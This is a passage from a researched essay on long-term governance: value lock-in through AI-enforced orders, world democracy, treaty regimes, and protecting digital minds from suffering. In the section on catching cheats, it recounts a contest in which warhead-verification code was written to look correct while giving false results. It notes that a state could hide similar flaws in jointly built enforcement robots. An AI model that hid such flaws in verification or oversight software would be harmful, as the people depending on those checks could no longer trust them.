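MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, hopes that good practices could grow in the same way. He suggests that a one-month pause in AI development might give decision-makers time to see that they needed a longer one, and that a short constitutional convention could similarly lead to a longer one. Jacob Watts, a reader, replied that the cases differ because rulers who want power have the same motive throughout, whereas people who are deliberating may change their minds about whether to continue. Watts is right that this makes the benign process less dependable. He also pointed out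 that a series of temporary constitutions, each longer than the last, could itself gradually lead to lock-in.

### What could still end such an order

No order can last forever if the universe runs down. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog post by Technically Exists, uses this point against Bostrom's definition of a singleton. If every possible agency must eventually perish, for instance because no usable energy remains, then none can prevent all threats to its existence. The objection is correct but makes little difference to the risk of suffering, because the end could be trillions of years away.

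Unforeseen threats that arrive sooner matter more. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since one attack might bring down a centralised world but damage only part of a decentralised one. Their reliance on copies adds to the risk. Majority voting corrects independent errors, but enforcers descended from the same original could share an unnoticed flaw, and if they all failed together, voting would not correct the error. Whether rulers would still blunder, as the autocrats in Treisman's study did, depends largely on their advisers, and MacAskill expects superintelligent advice to make such mistakes much rarer.

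Enforcers might also come to disagree about what their goal requires. Finnveden and colleagues recommend leaving interpretation to a central source and training all other systems to follow it, because machines that each kept their own version of the goal might diverge and fight. A central source is easier to corrupt, so they suggest having several interpreters resolve their disagreements before issuing a ruling. Branches in distant galaxies could not consult each other, so they would need rules, agreed in advance, for resolving any conflict if they met again.

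Rulers may sometimes choose to change. Changes guided by incumbents are among the most common regime endings that Djuve and colleagues record, and perfect protection against rebels would not prevent them. But that category includes mergers of monarchies and transfers of colonies to self-rule, so it doesn't show that rulers often change their minds. MacAskill allows that a world dictator might hand over power or rethink his values, but thinks he is less likely to reflect seriously when nobody can make him listen to an opposing view. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could not later revise, but they would still count values as locked in if the people in power were free to abandon them but very unlikely to do so.

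A singleton could also lose its supremacy to an equally powerful alien civilisation. The best models known to Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the first sighting of one is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should leave each small cluster of galaxies permanently out of reach of the others. An order that controlled a whole cluster by then would never meet outsiders again.

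### Which forms could use these methods most easily

A ruler with one fixed goal has the least to specify to its enforcers. If the goal were to make everyone honour a particular religion, the enforcers would need to understand little besides that religion, and they could suppress science and philosophy without undermining the goal. An AI sovereign might already have such a goal and would not need to pass it on.

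A human dictator is more complicated, because he has many desires and they change. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy might pursue its own happiness and conflict with the others. The dictator would do better to use machines built to enforce his wishes, but he would have to decide whether they should still follow his original orders if his wishes later changed.

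A treaty regime based on a narrow agreement would be fairly easy to enforce. Machines that policed a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some unusual cases and still do their job if they stopped every serious violation. The states would need to verify that all military and police AI on every side would respect the treaty. A compromise singleton would be harder to enforce, since its machines would have to understand every party's values. But it would also gain the most from such machines, because groups that distrust one another could jointly build enforcers instead of relying on promises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) observes that such agreements could persist even if both parties came to regret them.

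A democracy is the hardest to specify. Its constitution must protect a way of making decisions without fixing what people decide, so its enforcers would have to distinguish voters who had changed their minds from voters who had been manipulated. They could not ban disturbing ideas, because voters need to hear them. Finnveden and colleagues also describe a possible conflict for an institution meant to keep power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology led the population to want a different system, the institution would have to give up one of these aims.

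They still think it may be good to build institutions that resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection. If a democratic singleton used such machines to uphold an entrenched ban on torture, the machines would enforce a ban that covered only humans just as reliably as one that covered every mind able to suffer.

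## Would voters keep a world government from causing mass suffering?

Voters would probably keep a world government from starving or massacring them as long as it stayed democratic. They would have much less reason to keep it from mistreating beings who cannot vote. In a future with digital minds, those beings could make up nearly everyone able to suffer.

### What the government would consist of

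People who argue about world government often have different institutions in mind. The international lawyer Richard Falk's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), requires at least a binding legal settlement of all disputes, the complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature able to enforce its laws, and some centralised leadership, but it does not require elections.

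*Global Government Revisited* (Cabrera 2017) describes a democratic world government with state, regional and global parliaments, a professional civil service, and a global executive with a cabinet. Courts and ombudsmen would hear complaints, and a constitution would set out individual rights. The lowest suitable level of government would make each decision. To persuade states to join, Cabrera would accept a less democratic executive that included delegates from member governments, as the European Union's does.

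Control of force is the hardest part to design. In 1946, Albert Einstein wrote that a world government should have sole control of offensive weapons. Cabrera would divide police and peacekeeping forces between global and regional bodies, assuming states had eventually given up their nuclear weapons. He hopes the world government could then protect people's rights without being strong enough to threaten them.

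Dividing the forces would make a coup at the centre less dangerous, but a region with its own troops might try to leave. Pavković (2015) points out in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?* that Cabrera himself identifies secession as a problem. To count as a singleton, a world democracy would have to be able to defeat any region that rebelled, and it could use the same troops to impose an unjust law.

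### The case for a world democracy

Cabrera mainly argues that separate states are bound to neglect foreigners. Their leaders depend on voters and elites at home, states are generally expected to put their own people first, and citizens judging their own country's conduct tend to side with it even when they try to be fair. A world government would have no human foreigners, and its courts could settle disputes between countries without belonging to either. The political theorist Joan Cocks replied that Cabrera too easily assumes the merits of such a government, even a democratic one.

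In *Global Democracy* (2008), the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that cooperation between sovereign states cannot solve problems such as war and environmental damage, and that world government is desirable in its own right. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019), he still wants a government that answers to an elected world assembly, but he now thinks climate change leaves no time to build one gradually, so a global despotism must come first. According to the philosopher Attila Tanyi, who edited the journal issue containing the paper, Tännsjö imagines the UN Security Council staging a coup. Tännsjö adds in a seminar abstract that national democracies could survive under this regime, but without their sovereignty. His plan depends on the despots giving up power even though nobody could force them to.

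In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, the political scientist Deudney (2016) says that nuclear weapons make a world of independent powers too dangerous to continue. They also block the way states used to form, through conquest, because a country that can easily destroy its enemies still cannot easily conquer them.

His solution is a world government without a world state. Countries would accept increasingly binding mutual restraints and slow down or dismantle their nuclear forces, an arrangement closer to a treaty regime than to Cabrera's parliament. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, reports that people who think nuclear weapons require a new world order have long been divided between those who want a world state and those who fear it would become a totalitarian despotism.

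### Kant's soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1795 that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that "a soulless despotism" would destroy the seed of good and then decay into anarchy. John Rawls agreed two centuries later, and thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom. It is hard to avoid both dangers, because a government that arms itself to prevent rebellion also becomes better equipped for tyranny. The book *Planet in Peril* favours a global federation, but its chapter *What Could Go Wrong?* (2022) acknowledges that one nation might capture the government and cause either an "Orwellian superstate" or a planetary civil war.

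Scholars disagree about why Kant opposed a world state. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating one by force. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant saw a greater danger of despotism even in a world state that people formed voluntarily.

On Fang's reading, Kant relied on public debate rather than elections to prevent despotism. Citizens argue about politics, learn from the argument and put pressure on their rulers. They join in partly because they want to be honoured and partly because they see that laws affect their interests. A world state's capital would be far from most citizens, and its laws would be so general that few people could tell what difference they made, so most would lose interest. Kant also believed that the danger of war restrains despots, because a strong state needs wealth and its people cannot produce wealth without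 some freedom. A world state would have no enemies to prepare for, so it would lack this restraint.

Fang cites research showing that people participate less in politics in larger communities. The Cato Institute thinks voters have little reason to study even their own country's policies, and it doubts that Americans would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese people, or vice versa. So even without a despot, a legislature that few people watched could openly license a cruel industry.

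Size alone does not make democracy impossible. India has more than a sixth of the world's people and has held competitive national elections since 1951, except during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977. Frank Abumere, writing in the issue Tanyi edited, also rejects the assumption that larger political units are more likely to become unstable and ungovernable.

Leaving most matters to local government might keep people interested. Fang replies that citizens who control their town council still cannot restrain a central government that oppresses everyone, and that Kant's theory of sovereignty allows no local body to resist the supreme power. Someone who rejects that theory could divide authority as the philosopher Thomas Pogge would, giving states the final say on some matters and a world government the final say on others.

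Even an attentive electorate can mistreat a permanent minority. A nation with 2 per cent of the world's population could lose every vote on its way of life for centuries without anyone breaking a rule. Michael Walzer argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions survive only with a degree of separation that a global state could not allow. Cabrera answers that people who defend a country's distinct culture often speak for its dominant group. He mentions that activists for India's Dalits, formerly called "untouchables", have appealed to the UN and the European Parliament for help against oppression at home. A world court could help the Dalits, who are already a minority in their own country, but a small nation that governs itself today might lose its independence and gain only the right to appeal to that court.

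### Famine and mass killing

The best-known evidence that elections prevent mass suffering concerns famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He relied more on comparing cases than on statistics. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people. Independent India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. China had neither opposition parties nor a free press when famine killed perhaps 30 million people between 1958 and 1961.

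Sen's explanation is that newspapers report hunger early and elected governments fear the voters who read about it. Relief is also affordable, because a famine rarely threatens more than about a tenth of a country's people.

Sen did not think democracy prevents ordinary hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of the whole Chinese famine every eight years or so. Indian voters who would not tolerate a famine still tolerated slower deprivation that killed more people over time.

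Later work weakened Sen's rule. In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (2009), Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argued that even an elected government can find it politically rational to ignore a famine that affects only a small share of the population. Their cross-country analysis supported the view that famines kill fewer people in democracies, but not the view that they kill none. Famine killed roughly a million people in Ireland in the 1840s, although Ireland elected about a hundred members of the parliament in London. Few Irish people could vote, so a defender of Sen can say that this was not a functioning democracy. But no famine could refute his rule if every failure counted as proof that a democracy was not functioning.

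The political scientist R. J. Rummel made a similar argument about murder by governments. In *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (1995), he estimated that states and similar groups murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding deaths in battle. He found that the concentration of political power explained the killing better than poverty, education or ethnic diversity did. He blamed democracies for only about 2 million of the deaths, and most of those victims were foreigners.

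Rummel's totals are very rough. The Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for about 70 per cent of them, and many historians consider his Soviet figure of 62 million far too high. Even if the true number were a quarter of that, the dictatorships he counted would still have killed far more people than the democracies.

Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) has a narrower design. She took 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and asked what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or political mass murder. Such killing was about three and a half times as likely in autocracies as in democracies. Countries that traded little with the rest of the world were also at greater risk. Because she studied only countries already in crisis, her figures leave out any crises that democracy prevented.

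Democracies have a worse record with enemy civilians. Alexander Downes, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), found that they targeted civilians in wars between states at least as readily as autocracies did, especially in long wars of attrition. Elected governments have therefore been much safer for their own voters than for outsiders. As far as human suffering is concerned, the strongest argument for a world government in which every adult could vote is that it would extend this protection to everyone.

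It is hard to know how far democracies' record depended on free neighbours. India imported large amounts of American wheat during the droughts of the mid-1960s, and more than a million people escaped the Irish famine by emigrating. *Singleton* asks whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France nearby, and whether the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen if their people had been unable to leave. It finds no good example of a large, isolated and recent democracy; Tokugawa Japan was isolated but not democratic.

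Some of the protection would remain even if there were no other countries. Newspapers could still report a famine, voters could still punish the government, and officials could move food from one region to another. It is less certain that free newspapers and elections would survive. India's elected government censored the press and jailed opponents during the Emergency, and voters could remove it in 1977 only because it chose to hold an election. A world government that chose not to hold one would face no pressure from abroad.

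### What voters do for farmed animals

Votes on animal farming show how voters treat beings who will never vote. In 2018, 63 per cent of California's voters backed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. In 2022, 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming within 25 years. The comparison is loose because the electorates were different, but it fits a familiar pattern in which many people will accept slightly higher prices to make animals' lives less miserable, but far fewer will give up factory farming.

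The analogy with famine fails for factory farming. Famine relief is cheap, the victims or their relatives can vote, and no voter's food supply depends on letting other people starve. Ending factory farming would raise the price of food for nearly every voter, and the animals could not vote for a politician who did it.

Some beings are safe without a vote because voters care about them. Most adults love some children, for example, and all adults have been children. Some people might become similarly attached to digital companions, but they would be less likely to care about a program that sorts invoices in a distant data centre, even if it suffered more.

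A world government would have one advantage over separate states. When a country bans cruel farms, shops may import the same products from abroad, so the ban hurts local farmers and may spare few animals. Under a global ban, shops would have nowhere else to import from.

Under a world government, a reform to reduce suffering would need the support of a global majority. Switzerland got rid of battery cages for hens in the early 1990s, two decades before the European Union's ban took full effect. If Swiss voters had needed the rest of the world to agree, they might have had to wait much longer, and other countries would have had no cage-free Swiss farms to learn from. A federal constitution could avoid this problem by setting a minimum standard that regions may exceed but not lower.

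### Copied voters

Letting digital minds vote is the obvious way to protect them, but software is easy to copy, so a single digital voter could multiply until its copies outnumbered the world's roughly six billion adult humans. This would take 33 doublings, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, or 66 days if the population doubled every two days.

Copies of a digital mind would vote alike at first, so whoever chose which mind to copy, perhaps a company with a large data centre, would in effect decide the election. Shulman and Bostrom warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

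The winners might not even protect other digital minds. A company could make billions of contented copies of one program, which would vote to let the company exploit a different kind of program. It could also design the exploited minds to approve of their treatment, and then giving them votes would only make the exploitation look legitimate.

One response is to let all copies of an original share a single vote. This would remove the incentive to copy voters but be unfair once the copies had lived different lives. Two humans could outvote a million copies put to work in terrible conditions. The government could instead reserve a fixed share of seats for digital minds, however many there were. New Zealand created four parliamentary seats for Māori in 1867 and kept the number at four until the 1990s, although the Māori population grew many times over. A fixed share would prevent a takeover but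 make digital minds a permanent minority.

Making new copies wait eighteen years before voting would give everyone else time to react, but a company willing to wait could still win. A direct limit on copying would be more effective, and it would also limit how many minds anyone could mistreat, which matters more for suffering risks than who wins an election. A singleton could enforce such a limit better than any one country, because nobody could move a data centre beyond its reach. But inspectors would have to monitor every large computer in the world, and a later government could use the same inspectors to find its opponents.

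### Speaking for those without votes

A constitution could protect beings that might be able to suffer without giving them the vote, by forbidding anyone to torment them. This would avoid the problem of copied voters, since a billion copies could have a right not to be tormented without controlling the government. It would still impose economic costs on voters if the economy depended on mistreating those copies.

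The wording of a right for digital minds would matter less than who could enforce it. Germany added animal protection to its constitution in 2002, but factory farming has continued there. The clause requires the state to protect animals within the constitutional order, so officials and judges must weigh animal welfare against other interests, including those of farmers. A useful right for digital minds would have to forbid particular kinds of treatment outright and let someone sue on their behalf.

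A world government could appoint someone to represent those who can't vote, such as animals and future generations. The Swiss canton of Zurich once had a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases. In 2010 about 70 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such a lawyer in every canton. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse within a few years. In both countries, voters or the legislators they elected decided whether those who couldn't vote would be represented.

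A representative for digital minds would need a secure budget, a long term of office and the power to inspect data centres without notice. She would also need the power to stop a suspicious programme at once, because minds that run so quickly might suffer greatly before a trial could be held. She could abuse this power by threatening to shut down computation the whole economy depends on unless her demands were met, so a court should have to confirm or lift her order within days.

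These arrangements also need some voters who care. A country can keep an animal lawyer without a majority of animal advocates, as long as there are enough of them to make abolishing the post unpopular. The best time to create strong protections would be before anyone's income depended on digital labour, because afterwards a powerful industry would oppose them.

### A constitution easy to mend or hard to subvert

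All these protections depend on a constitution that a hostile majority cannot easily rewrite, but such a constitution is also hard to fix. Article V of the United States Constitution requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, and it also barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

Suppose that 20 regions vote on each amendment, and that each region independently supports a good amendment with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. If 11 regions are enough to pass an amendment, about 76 per cent of good amendments and 13 per cent of bad ones will pass. If 15 are needed, those figures fall to 13 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The stricter rule blocks almost all bad amendments but also most good ones, so it makes sense only if the original constitution is already good.

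The probabilities could easily be reversed for beings without votes. If protecting digital minds was expensive, each region might support protection with probability 0.4 and its repeal with probability 0.6. A proposal to add protection would then have only a 0.2 per cent chance of passing under the stricter rule, while a proposal to repeal it would have a 76 per cent chance under the looser one.

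The constitution could set a lower threshold for extending protection than for withdrawing it. If extending it took 11 regions and withdrawing it took 15, either proposal would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing. Voters might then waste money protecting some machines that feel nothing, but that is a much smaller mistake than tormenting billions of minds that do feel. These thresholds should not apply to the right to vote, because mistakenly giving votes to minds that can copy themselves might be impossible to reverse.

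High thresholds do not stop a movement that is willing to use force. In 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws, by the two-thirds majority that the German constitution required. The government had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that half of all national constitutions since 1789 had lasted 19 years or less, and that those which were easier to amend tended to survive longer. People who cannot amend a constitution may replace it, but if machines enforced a world constitution, people might be unable to amend or replace it.

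A democratic world government would be more accountable to humans than any other form of rule by one body, but its accountability to other beings would depend on courts and appointed representatives. Its stability is the hardest property to judge, because no democracy has ever had to survive without others. It would correct mistakes well when the victims or their supporters could vote and the remedy was cheap, but less well when most voters profited from the mistake.

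Only a few rules would therefore be worth entrenching: free elections, a free press, limits on copying voters, and a ban on tormenting any being that might be able to suffer. It is harder to decide whether to entrench the test for which beings can suffer. The test has to be easy to revise as scientists learn more, but a majority that wanted cheap labour could then evade the ban without amending it, by appointing experts who concluded that the workers felt nothing.

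## Would a global treaty regime be safer than a world government?

A global treaty regime would be safer than a world government in one respect, because no single ruler could impose cruelty on the whole world. But unless its treaties covered what states do at home, each state could mistreat anyone inside its borders. Which arrangement is riskier depends on what the treaties cover and on whether a state can cheat or leave.

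### When treaties amount to a singleton

States have signed thousands of treaties without creating a singleton. A treaty regime would become one only if no state could withdraw from it or secretly break it on any matter that could threaten the regime. It would also need enough control over territory and resources to shape how the world develops.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi would call global bodies a world government, rather than a treaty regime, if they could directly enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons, but it cannot use force against them. Assadi admits that the boundary is fuzzy and isn't sure, for example, whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789.

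Assadi asks whether people can stop competition from leading to a future almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. He thinks three things could prevent such an outcome in future: a world government that bans harmful but advantageous practices, strong coordination among separate powers, or defences so strong that a community can ignore its rivals. If there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance that strong coordination is then also missing, and a 50 per cent chance that strong defence is missing too, the chance of an unchosen future is at least 21 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). Assadi suggests that coordination may be a more promising goal than world government, which brings a risk of global tyranny.

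Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, use a broader category, the "world system of governance". This is any set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority states accept as legitimate, and greatly eases cooperation. It could be a voluntary union or a world state with a monopoly on force. They treat the two much alike because either would lower the risk of human extinction. But the difference matters a great deal for suffering, because a voluntary union could keep a lasting peace among states that all ran torture camps, whereas a world state would have the power to close the camps or to build them everywhere.

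### Narrow in subject, deep in reach

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument for stronger global governance. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing states. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, as quoted in the essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

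Bostrom describes dangers that need different remedies. In "easy nukes", anyone can build a nuclear weapon out of common materials such as glass, metal and batteries. In "safe first strike", a state can destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation, so each state has a strong incentive to attack. A global institution could deal with safe first strike by ordering every state to disarm and sending inspectors. To deal with easy nukes, states would have to watch their own people closely enough to stop anyone who started building a bomb.

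He imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI systems classify what the wearer is doing, and officers look at anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its GDP. A state that refused to take part because it valued privacy would endanger everyone else, so a global institution might have to compel it.

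Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should build such a system, and he leaves open whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. He also confines his argument to the highest stakes, such as war between great powers and races to build weapons of mass destruction. States could still disagree about everything else, so a narrow treaty regime might be enough. But one superpower strong enough to impose order in an emergency would meet his requirements equally well, despite having little accountability. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

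A global treaty regime would avoid a single world tyrant, but if Bostrom's more alarming scenarios are realistic, it would also make local tyrants harder to overthrow. Even a treaty on a narrow subject could require surveillance of every home. Every state, including those that torture dissidents, would need the means to watch its whole population, and Bostrom accepts that better surveillance could help despots survive rebellions. A dictator could also truthfully say that the treaty obliged him to watch everyone.

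The same problem could arise with the ability to run digital minds, which Baumann, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists as a risk factor. States could enforce a treaty by inspecting a few thousand buildings if running digital minds required a large data centre, but they would have to police individuals if a home computer were enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. If people willing to torment digital minds were as common, there would be more than 8,000 of them in a population of eight billion.

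### Catching cheats

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then expanded its secret weapons programme. According to a history that Jebari and Adler cite, the programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. Inspections can also miss a secret programme. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA inspected its declared nuclear sites, but inspectors uncovered its weapons programme only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

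Software gives states new ways to cheat on treaties. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote code for a device that would check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. The code had to look correct to expert readers but give false results. The winning program accepted objects that contained very little fissile material, so a state could have taken credit for dismantling fake warheads and kept the real ones. If rival states jointly built robots to enforce their treaties, one of them could hide similar flaws in the robots' software.

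Assadi also mentions technologies that might help honest states. Reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader meant to keep a promise, and some cryptographic methods can prove one fact without revealing others. He thinks it is far too early to say whether technology will favour honesty or deception.

A treaty against suffering would be harder to verify than a treaty against weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no instrument for detecting whether a program is in pain. They would have to rely on observable signs, such as the size of a computation, the type of program, or evidence that its owner is punishing it. A state that wanted to exploit digital minds would then look for designs that could pass the inspection even though they suffered.

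### Making a promise hold

Even rivals who agree on the facts may be unable to make a deal. Assadi gives the case of two countries that both expect the stronger one to win a war with 60 per cent probability. They could avoid fighting by agreeing that the stronger country gets 60 per cent of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger still, and the weaker country has no assurance that its rival won't later demand the rest.

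To deter cheating, the political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues have proposed that members of environmental treaties deposit large sums when they join and lose the money if they break the rules. Assadi thinks the method could extend to peace treaties. However, a deposit would do little to deter a ruler who expected to take over the world by cheating.

Trade restrictions can also put pressure on states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member has joined. Industry had affordable substitutes, however, so compliance cost little. Sanctions have been much less effective against North Korea, which tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017.

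A promise to treat digital workers well might be closer to the North Korean case if their labour was very profitable. Bostrom considers a private action that saves each person a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. Cruelty to digital minds would be even more tempting, because the people who profited would not be its victims.

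### Leaving

States rarely leave treaties. Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements registered with the UN since 1945. That is fewer than one withdrawal for every three agreements, even though many agreements have dozens of members. Jebari and Adler summarise the political scientist Robert Keohane's explanation that international institutions take much effort to set up but little to maintain, so members usually do better by staying than by negotiating a replacement.

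A low rate of withdrawal would not be enough to sustain a singleton. If each of 190 states has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaves within ten years is 85 per cent. Even if only five states are powerful enough for their departure to matter, the chance of losing one within a century is 39 per cent. The risk could be higher, because one departure can cause another. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear arsenals.

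North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how much damage a single exit can do. The treaty allows a member to leave if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice, which gives other states time to respond. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one day remained. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than three years later.

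The political scientist Alexander Wendt believes that only a world state could stop countries from opting out, and he guesses that one will form within about 200 years. Deudney's system of mutual restraint would leave states in place, and he thinks it could be stable if every state depended on it for security. According to Jebari and Adler, he expects this to hold only while Earth is the sole geopolitical power. Settlers on another planet might need nothing from the regime. John Mearsheimer doubts that such institutions can restrain great powers, because he thinks they mostly serve the interests of the powerful states that run them.

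Preventing states from leaving a treaty regime could also do harm. The regime might become cruel, for instance by requiring states to return escaped digital minds to their owners. A state that could leave might then shelter the victims and show others a better policy, but a regime strong enough to keep every dangerous state in would also stop this one from leaving.

### The UN Charter

If members cannot leave a treaty, their only remedy for its mistakes is to amend it. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and any amendment needs the support of two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Members have adopted amendments only three times, in 1963, 1965 and 1971, to enlarge two councils and adjust a related voting rule, and the Charter still lists the Soviet Union as a permanent member.

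The Charter's origins help explain this rigidity. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report in *Research note on the UN Charter* that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had agreed on the Charter's main features before the San Francisco conference opened in 1945. The US Congress insisted on a veto, and the Soviet Union would not have accepted an American veto without its own. France's seat, which still lets it block any amendment, was much less inevitable. Churchill wanted a second European power to balance American influence, and the French had to be persuaded to accept the seat.

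The Charter also makes the Security Council's decisions binding on every member and requires members to supply troops when the Council asks. The Military Staff Committee was supposed to help direct those troops, but Cold War hostility had made it effectively defunct by 1948. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and allowed no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union blocked it. So the Charter has lasted without giving the UN the power it would need to be a singleton.

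The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) proposes completely modernising the UN Charter. States have replaced an organisation of this kind only once, when a world war led them to replace the League of Nations, which had collapsed in less than twenty years.

Some treaties are more flexible. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the decision binds those who voted against it. A treaty on suffering could use a similar rule to add new kinds of mind to a protected list. States that profited from those minds would probably see that they could be outvoted and refuse to sign unless they had a veto.

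### Who would decide under a treaty on AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation that would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The organisation would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the organisation's approval to train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ computational operations.

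Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies could not vote. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including amendments, enforcement and the goals given to the AI, would need two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could veto any of them, including a penalty for its own violations.

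The two-thirds rule offers less protection than it appears to. The founders would hold 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision even if every other country objected. If companies bought all the shares on general sale and only countries' votes were counted, the American share would rise to 67.5 per cent (52/77), and the United States could pass major decisions alone. The proposal guards against this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

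Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each founder would keep part of the encrypted model. These measures might matter more than the votes, since they could stop a member that decided to ignore the treaty. Countries that trained forbidden models would also lose all AI-related trade.

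The arrangement is meant to be temporary, with permanent rules due within five years of the creation of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft does not specify what happens if the members fail to agree by then, and it has no withdrawal clause. An American government that liked the interim rules would have little reason to hurry. The risk would be greater if the project had by then become a world government in practice.

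The treaty would do little to protect those who might suffer. It would promise countries in good standing outside the project that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty or to persecute people on their own soil. The draft does not mention animals or digital minds. Forethought acknowledges elsewhere that most beings with moral status would be unrepresented under either a coalition of democracies or a global democracy. It also acknowledges that fixed voting shares could become badly disproportionate if populations grew at different rates, but still favours them because otherwise a country could gain power by multiplying its citizens.

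Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also describes a convention that would begin when AI reached certain thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while states drafted treaties, though it is unclear whether anyone could enforce the treaties. A month looks very short compared with the time it took to draft the UN Charter. An American committee met 45 times over nine months to produce an early draft, and the San Francisco conference took another two months after the great powers had settled the main points.

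States could instead agree not to build superintelligence for now. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an international halt until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to continue, which might take decades. In their judgement, the risk that a halt would lock in something bad, such as a global authoritarian regime, is "mid", while the same risk from an American race for dominance is "high". But a halt would have to restrict powerful chips and computing centres throughout, so it would need much of the same inspection system as a treaty on digital minds.

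### What binds states now

No treaty in force limits how powerful AI systems may be or protects digital minds. The treaty regime for nuclear weapons is the most developed, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

More than 170 states have joined the UN Convention against Torture. It covers severe pain that officials intentionally inflict, or allow others to inflict, on "a person", so it does not protect animals and probably does not protect software. An optional protocol lets inspectors visit prisons, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined it. Any member can leave the convention on a year's notice.

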